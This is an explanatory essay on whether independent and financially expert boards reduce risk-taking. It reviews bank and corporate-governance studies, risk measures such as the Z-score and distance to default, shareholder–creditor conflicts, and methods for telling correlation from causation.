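# Do independent and expert boards reduce corporate risk-taking? The evidence and what it implies for AI developers

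## What boards do and how researchers measure independence, expertise and risk

A company's board of directors is the small group of people who oversee its executives on behalf of its owners. After scandals and financial crises, reformers regularly ask for more independent directors (people who hold no executive post at the company and have no material tie to it or its managers) or for more directors who understand the business. Some now ask the same of companies that build advanced AI. These directors may not make companies more careful, though reformers expect them to. Independent directors still answer to shareholders, who may gain from a gamble that managers would rather avoid, and directors who understand a complicated bet may see a reason to make it. The evidence from banks is mixed. *Risk Taking by Banks* (Brandão Marques, Oppers and colleagues, 2014), an International Monetary Fund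 study of more than 800 banks in 72 countries, found that banks with more independent directors tended to take less risk. Banks whose independent directors had more financial experience tended to take more, though that relationship reversed in the crisis year of 2008.

### What a board decides

Boards appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company, and they approve the largest decisions, such as a merger or an issue of new shares. The current listing rules of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) give a fair picture of their routine work. Under these rules, committees of independent directors choose or recommend candidates for the board, evaluate the chief executive's performance, set the chief executive's pay based on that evaluation, and oversee the accounts and the auditors. The audit committee must also discuss the company's policies on risk assessment and risk management.

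Researchers usually divide a board's work into monitoring and advising. Directors monitor executives by checking what they have done and rewarding or removing them for it, and advise them on what to do next, such as whether to enter a new market. Monitoring well requires distance from the executives, while advising well requires knowledge of the business and the executives' trust. Trust matters because outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from the people they oversee, and an executive who expects punishment for bad news has a reason to share less of it. Advice does not always favour caution. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, point out that where a government backs a bank's debts, shareholders may want a board that advises managers to make risky investments.

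Board structure also varies by country. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, India and Italy, most companies have a one-tier board, on which executives and outside directors sit together. Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Poland use two tiers, with a management board of executives that runs the company day to day and a separate supervisory board that appoints and monitors them. Cross-country studies therefore have to decide which board to count. Brandão Marques and colleagues sensibly count only the supervisory board, but a given percentage of independent directors then describes a somewhat different body in Germany than in the United States.

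### Independence

Most American studies use the stock exchanges' definition of independence, which the exchanges rewrote after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. In February 2002 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, asked the exchanges to review their governance rules. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate accounting and audit, that summer. The SEC (2003) approved new rules for the NYSE and Nasdaq in November 2003. Most listed companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004, and no later than 31 October 2004.

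Both exchanges now required a majority of independent directors. At each, the board itself has to decide whether a director is independent; on the NYSE it must find that he or she has no "material relationship" with the company. On top of that judgment sit fixed tests, and a director who fails one cannot count as independent whatever the board thinks. These were the main ones in 2003:

| Disqualifying tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
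|---|---|---|
| Employment | Director worked for the company, or a close relative was an executive officer, within three years | The same |
| Payments to the director or a close relative, apart from board fees | More than $100,000 a year | More than $60,000 a year |
| Business between the company and the director's own firm | More than $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater | More than $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |
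| Pay committees | Director or a close relative is an executive at a firm where one of this company's executives sits on the pay committee | The same |

Other tests cover ties to the company's auditor. Both exchanges have since raised the limit on payments to $120,000. When the SEC (2008) approved Nasdaq's change, it noted that a director who receives less than the limit does not automatically count as independent, because the board must still find that no relationship would interfere with the director's judgment.

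This definition concerns only independence from management. The NYSE manual is explicit about this, and under its rules even a large shareholding does not by itself rule someone out. An investor who owns a tenth of the company and wants it to take big risks can therefore be an independent director. The definition also leaves out much of what most people mean by independence, since a thirty-year friendship with the chief executive does not disqualify a director under any of the fixed tests.

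The rules also apply only to listed companies, and they exempt any company in which one person, group or firm holds more than half of the votes from the majority requirement. Boards changed quickly where the rules did apply. Among the US financial institutions that Minton and colleagues studied, the average share of independent directors rose from about 58 percent in 2001 to 72 percent in 2003 and more than 78 percent in 2008. Researchers have used the rules as an experiment because some companies had to change their boards while others already complied. The meaning of "independent" is looser outside the United States. Brandão Marques and colleagues rely on what each bank reports, and they warn that some countries treat large shareholders as independent and others do not.

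### Expertise

No regulator's definition dominates research on expertise in the same way. The NYSE requires every member of the audit committee to be financially literate and at least one to have accounting or financial management expertise, but it lets each board decide what those terms mean. Researchers have written their own definitions, which differ enough to change which directors count as experts.

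Minton and colleagues count an independent director as a financial expert if he or she works, or worked before retiring, at a financial institution, in a finance post at another kind of company, as a professor of finance, accounting, economics or business, or as a professional investor. They measure a board's expertise as the share of its independent directors who are experts. The average share rose from 22 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2008, and more than a fifth of the institutions had no expert among their independent directors. Commercial bankers made up only 12 percent of the experts. Fernandes and Fich, whose work Minton and colleagues discuss, instead average the directors' years of banking experience. Brandão Marques and colleagues calculate the share of each independent director's career spent in the financial sector.

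Suppose a board has two independent directors. One was treasurer of an airline for thirty years. The other worked in a bank for ten years and then practised law for thirty. The job-based definition makes the treasurer an expert and probably leaves out the lawyer. Counting years in banking gives the treasurer zero and the lawyer ten, and measuring those years as a share of each career gives them zero and a quarter. Minton and colleagues report very different results from Fernandes and Fich, and suspect this is partly because the studies define expertise differently and partly because they use different samples of banks and control variables. The definition of an expert is therefore the first thing to check when two studies disagree about whether experts make banks safer.

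### Measures of risk

The simplest measure uses the share price. **Total risk** is the standard deviation of a company's daily stock returns, usually over a year:

σ = √[ Σ(rₜ − r̄)² / (T − 1) ]

Here rₜ is the return on day t, r̄ is the average return, and T is the number of days. For the institutions Minton and colleagues studied, this measure averaged 1.6 percent a day from 2003 to 2006 and 3.6 percent in 2007 and 2008.

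Part of that movement comes from the market as a whole. To separate it, researchers fit the equation rₜ = α + β·mₜ + εₜ, in which mₜ is the market's return, β (beta) is the stock's sensitivity to the market, and εₜ is whatever the market does not explain. The standard deviation of ε is **firm-specific risk**, also known as idiosyncratic risk. The pieces add up as variances:

σ² = β²·σₘ² + σ_ε²

If a stock has total risk of 2 percent a day and a beta of 1.2, and the market's volatility is 1 percent a day, the stock's firm-specific risk is √(4 − 1.44), or 1.6 percent a day.

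The remaining measures ask how close a company is to failure. Take an imaginary bank with assets of $100 billion, debts (including deposits) of $92 billion and therefore equity of $8 billion. In an average year it earns 1 percent on its assets, and the standard deviation of that return is 1.5 percentage points. Its **Z-score** is

Z = (ROA + E/A) / σ(ROA) = (1 + 8) / 1.5 = 6

where ROA is the return on assets and E/A the ratio of equity to assets. The bank becomes insolvent if it loses 8 percent of its assets in a year. That is 9 points below its usual result, or six standard deviations. If its earnings became twice as variable, the score would fall to 3. A lower score means a riskier bank, although some studies, including that of Brandão Marques and colleagues, reverse the sign so that higher always means riskier.

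**Distance to default** applies the same idea to market values:

DD = [ ln(V/D) + (μ − σ²/2)·T ] / (σ·√T)

V is the market value of the assets, D the debts, μ the expected growth rate of the assets, σ their yearly volatility and T the horizon in years. If the imaginary bank's assets have a market value of $100 billion, no expected growth and a volatility of 4 percent, DD over one year is about 2.1. The rough version gives 2, because assets exceed debts by $8 billion and one standard deviation is $4 billion. Economists can't observe V or σ directly, so they infer them from share prices with a method that Robert Merton published in 1974. It treats equity as an option on the assets, because shareholders keep whatever is left after the debts are paid and get nothing if the assets fall short.

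Bank regulators prefer the **Tier 1 ratio**, which is core capital (mostly shareholders' equity) divided by risk-weighted assets. They weight each kind of asset by how risky they judge it to be. Suppose the bank holds $20 billion of government bonds at a weight of zero, $40 billion of home loans at 50 percent and $40 billion of company loans at 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are $60 billion, and if all $8 billion of its equity counts as core capital, the ratio is 8/60, or 13.3 percent. If it sells the government bonds and lends the money to companies, the ratio drops to 10 percent, even though its equity and total assets have not changed. The ratio's weakness is that a dangerous asset with a low weight barely changes it.

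All of these describe one bank by itself. Measures of its **contribution to system-wide risk** ask what happens to it when everyone else is in trouble too. One of them, marginal expected shortfall, is the average fall in a bank's share price on days when the whole market drops by more than 2 percent. Another estimates how much capital the bank would lack in a crisis:

Shortfall = k·D − (1 − k)·(1 − L)·W

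Here W is the market value of the bank's equity, L is the fraction of that value a crisis would destroy, and k is the ratio of capital to assets the bank needs to function. If k is 8 percent and a crisis halves its equity, the imaginary bank would be short $3.68 billion. Other banks would be short at the same time, so private investors might not supply the money, and the government might have to. A bank's share of the total shortfall then measures how much it adds to systemic risk.

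Almost all of these measures require traded shares. The Z-score and the Tier 1 ratio can be calculated from a bank's accounts alone, so research on savings banks without shareholders relies on accounting figures.

### Risk taken, shareholder losses and harm to outsiders

Boards can affect three separate outcomes, and a board can lower one while raising another. Volatility, Z-score, distance to default and the Tier 1 ratio, measured before a crisis, show the risk that a company has taken on. Stock returns during the crisis show what its shareholders lost. Neither set of measures shows the third outcome, the harm to depositors, other creditors, taxpayers and other banks. Economists call this harm an externality, a cost of the company's actions that falls on people outside it.

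A bank's losses don't always reflect the risks it took, partly because some reckless banks are lucky and avoid large losses. Some risks also stay hidden for years. For example, a bank that sells insurance against a rare disaster collects steady premiums, so its volatility is low and its Z-score is high until the disaster happens.

Shareholder losses and harm to outsiders can even move in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the crisis cut the imaginary bank's equity to $4 billion. Its board could wait and hope for a recovery, or it could restore the capital ratio to 8 percent by selling $3.68 billion of new shares and using the proceeds to repay debt. The sale would make the creditors much safer and the taxpayer less likely to pay. But even if the new shares sold at a fair price, the old shareholders would own only 52 percent of the bank and would have to share any recovery with the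 new ones. In a study that measured performance by stock return, this board might well score worse for a decision that protected creditors and taxpayers.

Real data show the same kind of split between measures of risk. Brandão Marques and colleagues follow banks from 2005 to 2013 and find that board independence is associated with lower share-price volatility (a t-statistic of −3.8, where anything beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance) and smaller losses on a stock's worst days (−5.0). It has no detectable relationship with marginal expected shortfall, which measures how much a bank's shares lose when the whole market falls (0.4). Minton and colleagues find a similar pattern in the United States. Banks with more independent boards had lower total risk before the crisis and no consistent difference in returns during it, yet they were more likely to receive money from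 the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the US government's 2008 rescue fund. Minton and colleagues rightly call that last result hard to interpret, because a bank might have taken the money because it was weak or because the money was cheap, or officials might have preferred to give it to banks with respectable boards.

Less risk is not always better, because companies exist partly to take risks that pay off. Brandão Marques and colleagues say that their results do not separate healthy risks from hazardous ones. Even the measures of system-wide risk count only losses that pass through a bank's own capital. If a company's factory poisons a river and the company never has to pay for it, its share price, Z-score and distance to default can all stay the same.

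## Why directors who serve shareholders may want more risk

A board that answers to shareholders will push a company towards the amount of risk that suits shareholders. Managers may prefer more or less risk than that. Creditors usually prefer less, and people outside the company can suffer from risks that suit both shareholders and creditors. In *Bank Governance*, Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026) use these conflicts to explain bank failures. They argue that policymakers after 2008 worried too much about managers who neglect shareholders and too little about managers who serve shareholders at the expense of creditors and taxpayers.

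### Managers against shareholders

Suppose a company worth $100 million can take on a project that will add $30 million to its value or subtract $20 million, with equal odds. On average the project gains $5 million. An investor who has spread $1 million evenly over a hundred companies will gain $3,000 or lose $2,000, and should want the company to go ahead. The chief executive owns 2 percent of the shares, so her stake will gain $600,000 or lose $400,000. If failure would also cost her a job worth $3 million in future pay, she loses $1.4 million on average by approving the project. She has good reason to refuse even if she doesn't mind risk, and most people with so much at stake in one company do mind it.

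Early researchers on company boards worried that managers took too little risk. Brandão Marques and colleagues note that this concern is partly why modern executive pay includes shares and stock options.

In *Playing it Safe?* (working paper 2014, journal article 2016), Gormley and Matsa looked for this caution in real companies, using laws that 33 US states passed between 1985 and 1997 to make hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. Under a typical law, an investor who built up a large stake without the board's prior approval could not merge with the company for three to five years. Managers therefore had less to fear from shareholders who disliked their decisions.

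Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, even if they were headquartered elsewhere, as more than 60 percent of the companies in the study were. Gormley and Matsa could therefore compare companies in the same industry and headquartered in the same state, only some of which had gained protection. They measured how much the protected companies changed relative to the others, a method called difference-in-differences.

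The protected companies took less risk. Their stock volatility fell by 2.3 percentage points relative to the others, a drop of about 5 percent, and their cash holdings rose by about 13 percent. They also made 27 percent more acquisitions. Two-thirds of the extra deals were in industries new to the buyer, which lowers risk because a slump in one industry may not affect another. Shareholders could have diversified more cheaply by buying shares in both companies. When companies announced acquisitions after the laws passed, their average abnormal stock return was −1.2 percent.

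The acquisitions help to rule out two other explanations, that managers had become lazy or that they wanted to run larger companies. Lazy managers would have held more cash and started fewer risky projects, but they would be unlikely to buy other companies. If managers had wanted to run larger companies, acquisitions should have increased most at companies with plenty of spare cash and little debt. Instead, Gormley and Matsa found that companies with above-median debt made about 30 percent more diversifying acquisitions than similar companies without protection, while those with below-median debt showed no increase. The increase also occurred only at companies whose managers owned an above-median share of the stock, and it was largest where the chief executive was under 55 and had more of a career left to protect.

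These results are good evidence that many managers prefer less risk than shareholders do, although the fall in volatility was modest and the estimated fall in cash-flow volatility was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The ownership result also suggests that paying managers with more shares can make them more careful, because it ties their wealth more closely to the company. Stock options may work differently, because their holder gains when the share price rises but loses nothing further once the price falls below the option's exercise price.

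Gormley and Matsa's evidence applies to boards only indirectly, because the laws they studied changed the threat of a takeover but not the make-up of boards. Directors who press managers to serve shareholders should have the opposite effect from antitakeover laws and lead to more volatility, less idle cash and fewer defensive acquisitions.

Bank managers and staff can also take more risk than even shareholders would like, as Brandão Marques and colleagues describe. Senior bankers have to leave many decisions to junior staff whose work is hard to check, so they pay those staff for measured results. A banker can then make loans that look profitable now but carry hidden risks, collect the bonuses, and leave before the borrowers default. Employees may also have little idea how their own bets add to the bank's total risk. In this case, a director who serves shareholders will want tighter limits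 on risk and bonuses paid only after several years.

### Shareholders against creditors

Shareholders have limited liability, meaning that they can lose no more than they invested. If a company's assets are worth V and its debts are D, the shareholders' stake is worth

E = max(V − D, 0)

Creditors get at most D, however well the company does, and bear the losses beyond the shareholders' stake.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called the costs of this difference the agency costs of debt. They argued that lenders would not put large sums into a company whose owner had invested very little, because the owner would be tempted to take long shots, keeping most of the gain if they succeeded and leaving lenders with most of the loss if they failed. Economists call this risk-shifting. According to Becht and colleagues, this danger explains why large companies financed almost entirely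 by debt are rare in most industries. Banks are the exception, with a typical leverage ratio of about ten to one.

Brandão Marques and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a bank that owes $200 and is considering a project that costs $100. The project pays $150 or nothing, with equal odds, so it loses $25 on average and the bank should turn it down. The shareholders' view depends on how much equity they have left:

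| | Equity of $100 | Equity of $50 | No equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets before the project | $300 | $250 | $200 |
| Equity if the project fails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Equity if it succeeds | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| Average equity with the project | $75 | $50 | $25 |
| Shareholders' average gain or loss | −$25 | $0 | +$25 |
| Creditors' average gain or loss | $0 | −$25 | −$50 |
| Combined loss | −$25 | −$25 | −$25 |

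For any starting equity E between zero and $100, the shareholders' average gain is

½(E + 50) − E = 25 − E/2

and the creditors' is E/2 − 50. The two always add up to −$25. Each dollar of equity the bank loses makes the gamble 50 cents more attractive to shareholders, and below $50 they prefer to take it. A director who cared only about shareholders would vote against the project in a healthy bank and for it in a failing one.

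The project in this example is very large, at between a third and a half of the bank's assets. If the bank with $50 of equity bet only $10 on the same terms, failure would leave it with $40. Creditors would lose nothing, and shareholders would bear the whole average loss of $2.50. Shareholders therefore gain from a bad bet only if it is large enough to wipe out the equity, or if many small bets fail together, as thousands of mortgages can when house prices fall across a country.

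Shareholders want risk most when a bank is close to failure, and economists call the result gambling for resurrection. Becht and colleagues give the example of a bank with $30 of assets and $30 of debts that can spend $10 on a project with a 10 percent chance of paying $80 and a 90 percent chance of paying nothing. Success would leave shareholders with $70, so the project is worth $7 to them on average, while creditors lose $9 on average. If the bank could instead spend the $10 on something that returned $12 for certain, it would be $2 better off, whereas the risky project makes it $2 worse off on average. Shareholders would still prefer the risky project, because the safe one is worth only $2 to them.

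The same incentive makes shareholders reluctant to let a weak bank raise new capital. Becht and colleagues point to Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008. Its chief executive, Dick Fuld, had ample opportunity to raise capital in the year before the failure, but he waited until June and raised too little. They see the collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 as another case of a board that gambled on its shareholders' behalf.

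This can be reconciled with Gormley and Matsa, who found the most caution at companies with heavy debts and a higher risk of bankruptcy, because the two findings concern different people. As failure approaches, shareholders have less left to lose, while managers may still lose their jobs and reputations. The two groups can therefore disagree most when a company is in trouble, which is also when it matters most whether directors side with shareholders. Managers whose pay closely follows the share price may gamble too.

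Investors reacted to the antitakeover laws much as this argument predicts. Gormley and Matsa cite research finding that share prices fell when the press first reported a state's law, and other research finding that companies' bonds rose in value after the laws passed. Protecting managers apparently hurt shareholders and helped lenders. Lower risk is probably only part of the reason. Buyers in the 1980s often loaded the companies they took over with debt, which gave bondholders another reason to welcome fewer takeovers.

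### Guarantees as a put option

Lenders to an ordinary company can protect themselves by charging more, demanding collateral or writing limits on risk into the loan contract. Bank creditors do less of this, partly because they find it hard to tell what a bank owns, but more because governments insure deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money.

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed how to put a price on this protection. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, whatever it is worth at the time. If a bank fails with assets of V and insured deposits of D, the insurer takes the assets, pays the depositors in full and loses D − V. If the bank is solvent, the insurer pays nothing. The insurer's loss is therefore

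max(D − V, 0)

which is exactly what a put option on the bank's assets pays when its fixed price is D. The standard formula for pricing options then gives the value of the guarantee:

G = D·N(−d₂) − V·N(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here D is the present value of what the bank owes, σ is the yearly volatility of its assets, T is the number of years until the insurer next checks the bank, and N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability.

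Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and debts of $92 billion, and an insurer guarantees all the debts for one year. If the volatility of the assets is 4 percent, the guarantee is worth about $26 million. If the bank moves into riskier loans and the volatility doubles to 8 percent, the guarantee is worth about $590 million, almost 23 times as much, even though the assets are still worth $100 billion. If the insurer charges the same premium as before, the shareholders' stake becomes about $560 million more valuable at the insurer's expense.

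An insurer could remove this gain by raising its premium in step with the risk, but it would have to notice the change quickly, because a bank can change its portfolio much faster than a manufacturer can build a factory. The formula also leaves out the loyal customers and future profits that a bank would lose by failing. Shareholders who want to protect these may turn down gambles that the formula makes attractive, though a bank with poor prospects has less to lose.

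Expected bailouts work as a similar option without a written contract. Creditors who expect the government to rescue a large bank lend to it at low interest rates even when they are uninsured, and the bank pays no premium for the guarantee. Although a rescue may wipe out the shareholders, they benefit beforehand because the bank's borrowing costs do not rise as it takes more risk. Becht and colleagues describe how troubled American savings institutions invested heavily in junk bonds (high-interest debt from companies with weak credit) in the 1980s, which greatly increased the eventual cost to taxpayers.

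If shareholders gain from risk in these ways, banks with more powerful shareholders should take more of it. In *Bank governance and regulation*, a summary of their 2009 study, Laeven and Levine measured owners' power by the size of their shareholdings and found that banks with more powerful owners tended to take greater risks. A large owner has both a reason to want risk and the votes to make managers take it. They also found that the same regulation could go with more risk at some banks and less at others, depending on who owned them.

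The finding supports the theory, but it is a correlation, which may arise simply because investors who like risk buy large stakes in risky banks. It also concerns owners, who may not control the directors. The kind of owner seems to matter too, since Brandão Marques and colleagues found less risk at banks with large institutional shareholders. One possible reason, suggested by Becht and colleagues, is that pension funds and life insurers often hold a good deal of debt as well as shares, so they have more to lose from risk-shifting.

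### The company against society

Shareholders can gain from harmful risks even when they have no conflict with creditors. A company with no debts might be able to spend $100 on a project that pays $220 or nothing, with equal odds. Its owners would gain $10 on average. If failure would also do $60 of damage to people outside the company who could not claim compensation from it, they would lose $30 on average, for a net loss of $20. The shareholders would still approve the project, and so would a director who understood the odds and served them faithfully.

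Banks impose this kind of cost when their failure damages other banks, the wider economy or public funds. Becht and colleagues report that 325 American banks failed between 2007 and 2010, costing the federal deposit insurance fund $79.3 billion. Private contracts cannot solve the problem because most of the people who would bear the cost are not party to them.

Researchers disagree about which conflict matters most at banks. Brandão Marques and colleagues say it is the conflict with society, while Becht and colleagues say it is the conflict between shareholders and creditors and propose board seats for creditors and deposit insurers. A director who represented creditors would have good reason to oppose the $100 project at the bank with $50 of equity or none, but no reason to oppose the project that harms only outsiders. If the creditors expected a bailout, that director might not resist gambling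 either. A deposit insurer's representative would be more useful in that case, because the insurer would expect to pay.

### What a board's loyalty should do to risk

The argument about shareholders and managers fits in a simple model. Let m be the risk that managers would choose if nobody interfered, s the risk that shareholders want, and w the board's power to make managers follow shareholders' wishes, from 0 to 1. The company's actual risk is then

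r = (1 − w)·m + w·s

Suppose a company's risk is a weighted average of the level shareholders want, s, and the level managers want, m, with weight w on s. Risk then changes by s − m for each unit increase in w. If shareholders want a yearly volatility of 30 percent and cautious managers want 20 percent, a reform that raises w from 0.5 to 0.7 increases volatility from 25 to 27 percent. If managers are chasing bonuses and want 40 percent, the same reform reduces volatility from 35 to 33 percent.

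Appointing directors with no ties to management may raise w, but it doesn't change s. Thin equity and government guarantees raise s, so a reform that makes one company safer could make a heavily indebted bank more dangerous. The model gives no weight to outsiders, however independent the directors are. Its testable prediction is that loyalty to shareholders should raise risk where managers are more cautious than shareholders and lower it where managers take risks for their own benefit.

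## Ordinary companies: does board independence cause lower risk?

It is hard to test the prediction that independent directors raise risk under cautious managers and lower it under reckless ones, because companies choose their directors. A company's risk may affect whom it chooses, or another factor, such as a dominant founder, may affect both. Because of this selection problem, a correlation between independent boards and low risk is poor evidence that the directors lowered the risk.

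### How boards come to be independent

In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) model a board's make-up as the result of bargaining, open or tacit, between the chief executive and the existing directors over who fills each vacancy. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able she seems compared with anyone the company could hire instead. She can hold out for directors who will monitor her less closely if she has performed well, but has to accept more independent ones after poor performance.

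Directors give way to a successful chief executive because checking on her is worth little to them. Suppose they believe she is worth μ more to the company than a replacement would be, but are unsure, with a standard deviation of σ. They can investigate, learn the true figure and dismiss her if it is negative. When μ is zero or more, the investigation is worth on average

value = σ·φ(μ/σ) − μ·N(−μ/σ)

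where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and N is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is $10 million, the investigation is worth about $4 million when μ is zero, $830,000 when μ is $10 million and $85,000 when μ is $20 million. It is also worth less when directors are surer of their opinion. With μ at $10 million and σ at only $5 million, the value drops to about $42,000. This is a simplified version of the model, but it has the same logic: information about the chief executive matters only if it could lead the board to replace her.

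Real boards follow this pattern. In *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012) studied 6,000 US companies from 1991 to 2003 and found that boards were less independent after good performance. They also found that the make-up of a company's board was closely associated with the company's risk, size, age, debt and growth opportunities.

Selection could therefore produce a correlation in either direction. A company whose share price has just collapsed will have volatile shares and a chief executive too weak to resist new independent directors, which makes independent boards look risky. A young company with a celebrated founder may also have volatile shares, but with a board full of the founder's friends, so independent boards look safer by comparison. *Corporate governance effects on market volatility* covers 38 non-financial companies in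 Portugal from 2007 to 2017 and reports that companies with more independent directors had higher systematic risk, the part of risk that comes from the market as a whole. Independent directors may have caused this, or riskier companies may have appointed more of them.

### Lags, fixed effects and company histories

The simplest remedy is to relate this year's risk to last year's board, because this year's risk can't have caused last year's appointments. But many causes last for years. A founder who loved risk and dominated the board in 2000 probably still did both in 2001, so the lag wouldn't separate the founder's influence from the board's.

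Firm fixed effects let researchers compare each company only with itself in years when its board was different. This removes the effect of causes that never change, such as being in the oil business. But the method assumes that past results don't influence the board, and Hermalin and Weisbach's model gives good reason to doubt that.

Suppose a company's volatility is normally 30 percent a year but jumps to 50 percent in a bad year. Shareholders are angry, so the company appoints more independent directors, and volatility returns to 30 percent, as it would have done anyway. Volatility averaged 40 percent over the two years before the appointments and 30 percent over the two years after. A fixed-effects estimate would wrongly attribute this 10-point fall to the new directors. Wintoki and colleagues show that this bias generally has the opposite sign to the effect of past results on the board.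 In this example, high risk led to more independence, so independence appears to lower risk.

Their own method, a dynamic panel estimate, allows boards to respond to the past. In outline, it starts from an equation for each company:

yₜ = ρ·yₜ₋₁ + β·Bₜ + γ·Xₜ + η + εₜ

Here y is the outcome, B is the board's independence, X stands for other features such as size, η is the company's permanent baseline and ε is the year's surprise. Subtracting each year's equation from the next one removes the baseline:

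Δyₜ = ρ·Δyₜ₋₁ + β·ΔBₜ + γ·ΔXₜ + Δεₜ

The change in the board may still be a reaction to last year's surprise, which is part of Δεₜ. The researcher therefore predicts the change from the company's board and results from two or more years earlier, which came before the surprise and so can't reflect it. The researcher then uses only the predicted part of the change to estimate β.

This method depends on demanding assumptions. Surprises in one year must be unrelated to surprises in the next. The equation must include everything that changes over time and affects both the board and the outcome. The old figures must also predict changes in the board reasonably well, and figures from further back usually predict them less well. Wintoki and colleagues acknowledge these limits. In their simulations, the standard tests could miss a faulty model when it distorted the estimate by less than about 25 percent.

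Their results depended heavily on the method. With a simple regression, they found a negative relationship between board independence and company performance. With fixed effects, the relationship became positive. When they instead added past performance to the simple regression, the share of variation it explained rose from 27 to 41 percent, and the coefficient on independence shrank by more than 90 percent and was indistinguishable from zero. They also found no relationship with the full dynamic estimate.

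The same warning applies to studies of risk, because volatility also persists from year to year and risk is associated with a board's make-up. Despite the result on performance, directors may still influence what a company does. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a survey of earlier research, also reported no link between a board's composition and performance, but it did report links between composition and the board's decisions on replacing the chief executive, buying other companies and setting pay.

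### Comparing changes after a new rule

Wintoki and colleagues themselves call natural experiments the "gold standard" where they exist. When a law makes some companies change their boards, the change is only partly the companies' own choice. Gormley and Matsa used takeover laws in this way, and some researchers on banks treat the 2008 crisis as a similar outside shock. The usual method is difference-in-differences, illustrated below with invented figures for average yearly volatility before and after a rule that takes effect in 2004.

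| | 2000 | 2001 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had to add independent directors | 56% | 50% | 38% |
| Companies that already complied | 42% | 40% | 33% |

Between 2001 and 2005 volatility fell by 12 points at the companies that had to change. It also fell by 7 points at the companies that didn't, so the new rule can't explain the whole drop. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

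(38 − 50) − (33 − 40) = −5 points

Judging by the compliant companies, the others' volatility would have fallen from 50 to 43 percent without the rule. It actually fell to 38 percent.

That guess is reasonable only if the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the rule. But the gap was already shrinking before the rule existed, from 14 points in 2000 to 10 points in 2001. The further 5-point drop over the next four years could easily be the same process continuing.

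A study can also find an effect that doesn't exist if the two groups of companies start with different volatility. Suppose the stock market became calmer after 2001 and every company's volatility fell by 30 percent. Volatility at the companies that had to change their boards might fall from 50 to 35 percent, and at the others from 40 to 28. The first group's fall is 3 percentage points larger, so a researcher who measured the change in percentage points would report that independent directors reduced risk, while one who measured the proportional change would find no effect.

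### A quarter less risk?

Jiraporn and Lee (2018), in *How do independent directors influence corporate risk-taking?*, used difference-in-differences to study the American reforms that followed the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. They compared companies whose boards lacked an independent majority with companies that already had one, and measured risk by the volatility of daily stock returns. They estimate that independence reduced total risk by 24.87 percent and firm-specific risk by 12.60 percent.

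Jiraporn and Lee also used propensity score matching, which pairs each company that had to change with a compliant company that looked equally likely to have to change, based on recorded features such as size. The results held, although matching can't balance features that nobody recorded. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*, they conclude that managers tend to take too much risk and that independent directors cause them to take less.

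This is a very large effect, about five times the 5 percent fall in volatility that Gormley and Matsa found after antitakeover laws. The change in the boards was modest by comparison. Of 983 companies in the S&P 1500 share index, excluding finance and utilities, 253 lacked an independent majority in 2001. Independent directors held an average of 43 percent of the seats at those companies before they complied. That is about four seats on a nine-member board, so such a company could comply by replacing one insider with one outsider. The fifth independent director may matter more than the others by giving outsiders control of the vote, but it is still surprising that replacing one director in nine would remove a quarter of a company's volatility.

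*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes how some companies did even less and complied by reclassifying existing directors as independent. This makes the size of Jiraporn and Lee's estimate harder to explain, because the average includes companies where little changed except how directors were classified. A defender of the estimate could reply that the effect must then have been even larger at companies that appointed new directors.

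The two percentages are also hard to reconcile. The stock in the earlier example has total risk of 2 percent a day, with a firm-specific part of 1.6 percent and a market part of 1.2 percent (the squares of the parts add up to the square of the total). Cutting total risk by 24.87 percent and firm-specific risk by 12.60 percent would bring them to about 1.50 and 1.40 percent. The market part would then have to fall by more than half, to 0.55 percent. If firm-specific movements made up more than about 74 percent of a stock's variance, which is common, the two reductions could not both happen.

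The percentages may come from separate regressions that do not describe one typical company. Still, much of the estimated effect seems to come from a reduction in market risk. A board could reduce that risk by cutting debt or leaving a business that rises and falls with the economy. A calmer stock market would also reduce it, even if boards did nothing, and the drop in percentage points would be largest at the companies that had been most exposed.

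US share prices swung widely while technology stocks collapsed between 2000 and 2002, and they were much steadier by the middle of the decade. Before the reform, the companies among the 983 without an independent majority were younger and slightly smaller than the rest, and had less debt and smaller boards. Young companies usually have more volatile shares, so this group's volatility had further to fall when the market settled.

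Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, note that companies had been adopting independent boards for years before the rules required it. Those that still lacked them had chosen not to adopt them, and probably had characteristics that led to that choice. Kay and Vojtech also count four requirements in the new rules: an independent majority on the board and fully independent committees for audit, nominations and pay. A company could therefore change its majority and several committees at about the same time, which makes it hard to attribute any change in risk to the majority alone.

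Accounting profits provide a check independent of the stock market. Before the reform, the standard deviation of yearly return on assets averaged 4.8 percentage points in both groups of the 983 companies. Afterwards it was 3.5 points at those that had already complied and 2.8 points at those that had to change. This supports Jiraporn and Lee, particularly as the groups started level. However, the later period starts in 2002 for the companies that had already complied, and on the date of compliance for each of the others. The troubled year of 2002 therefore counts as "before" for companies that complied in 2003 or 2004 and "after" for those that had already complied. That alone would make volatility appear to fall more at the companies that complied later.

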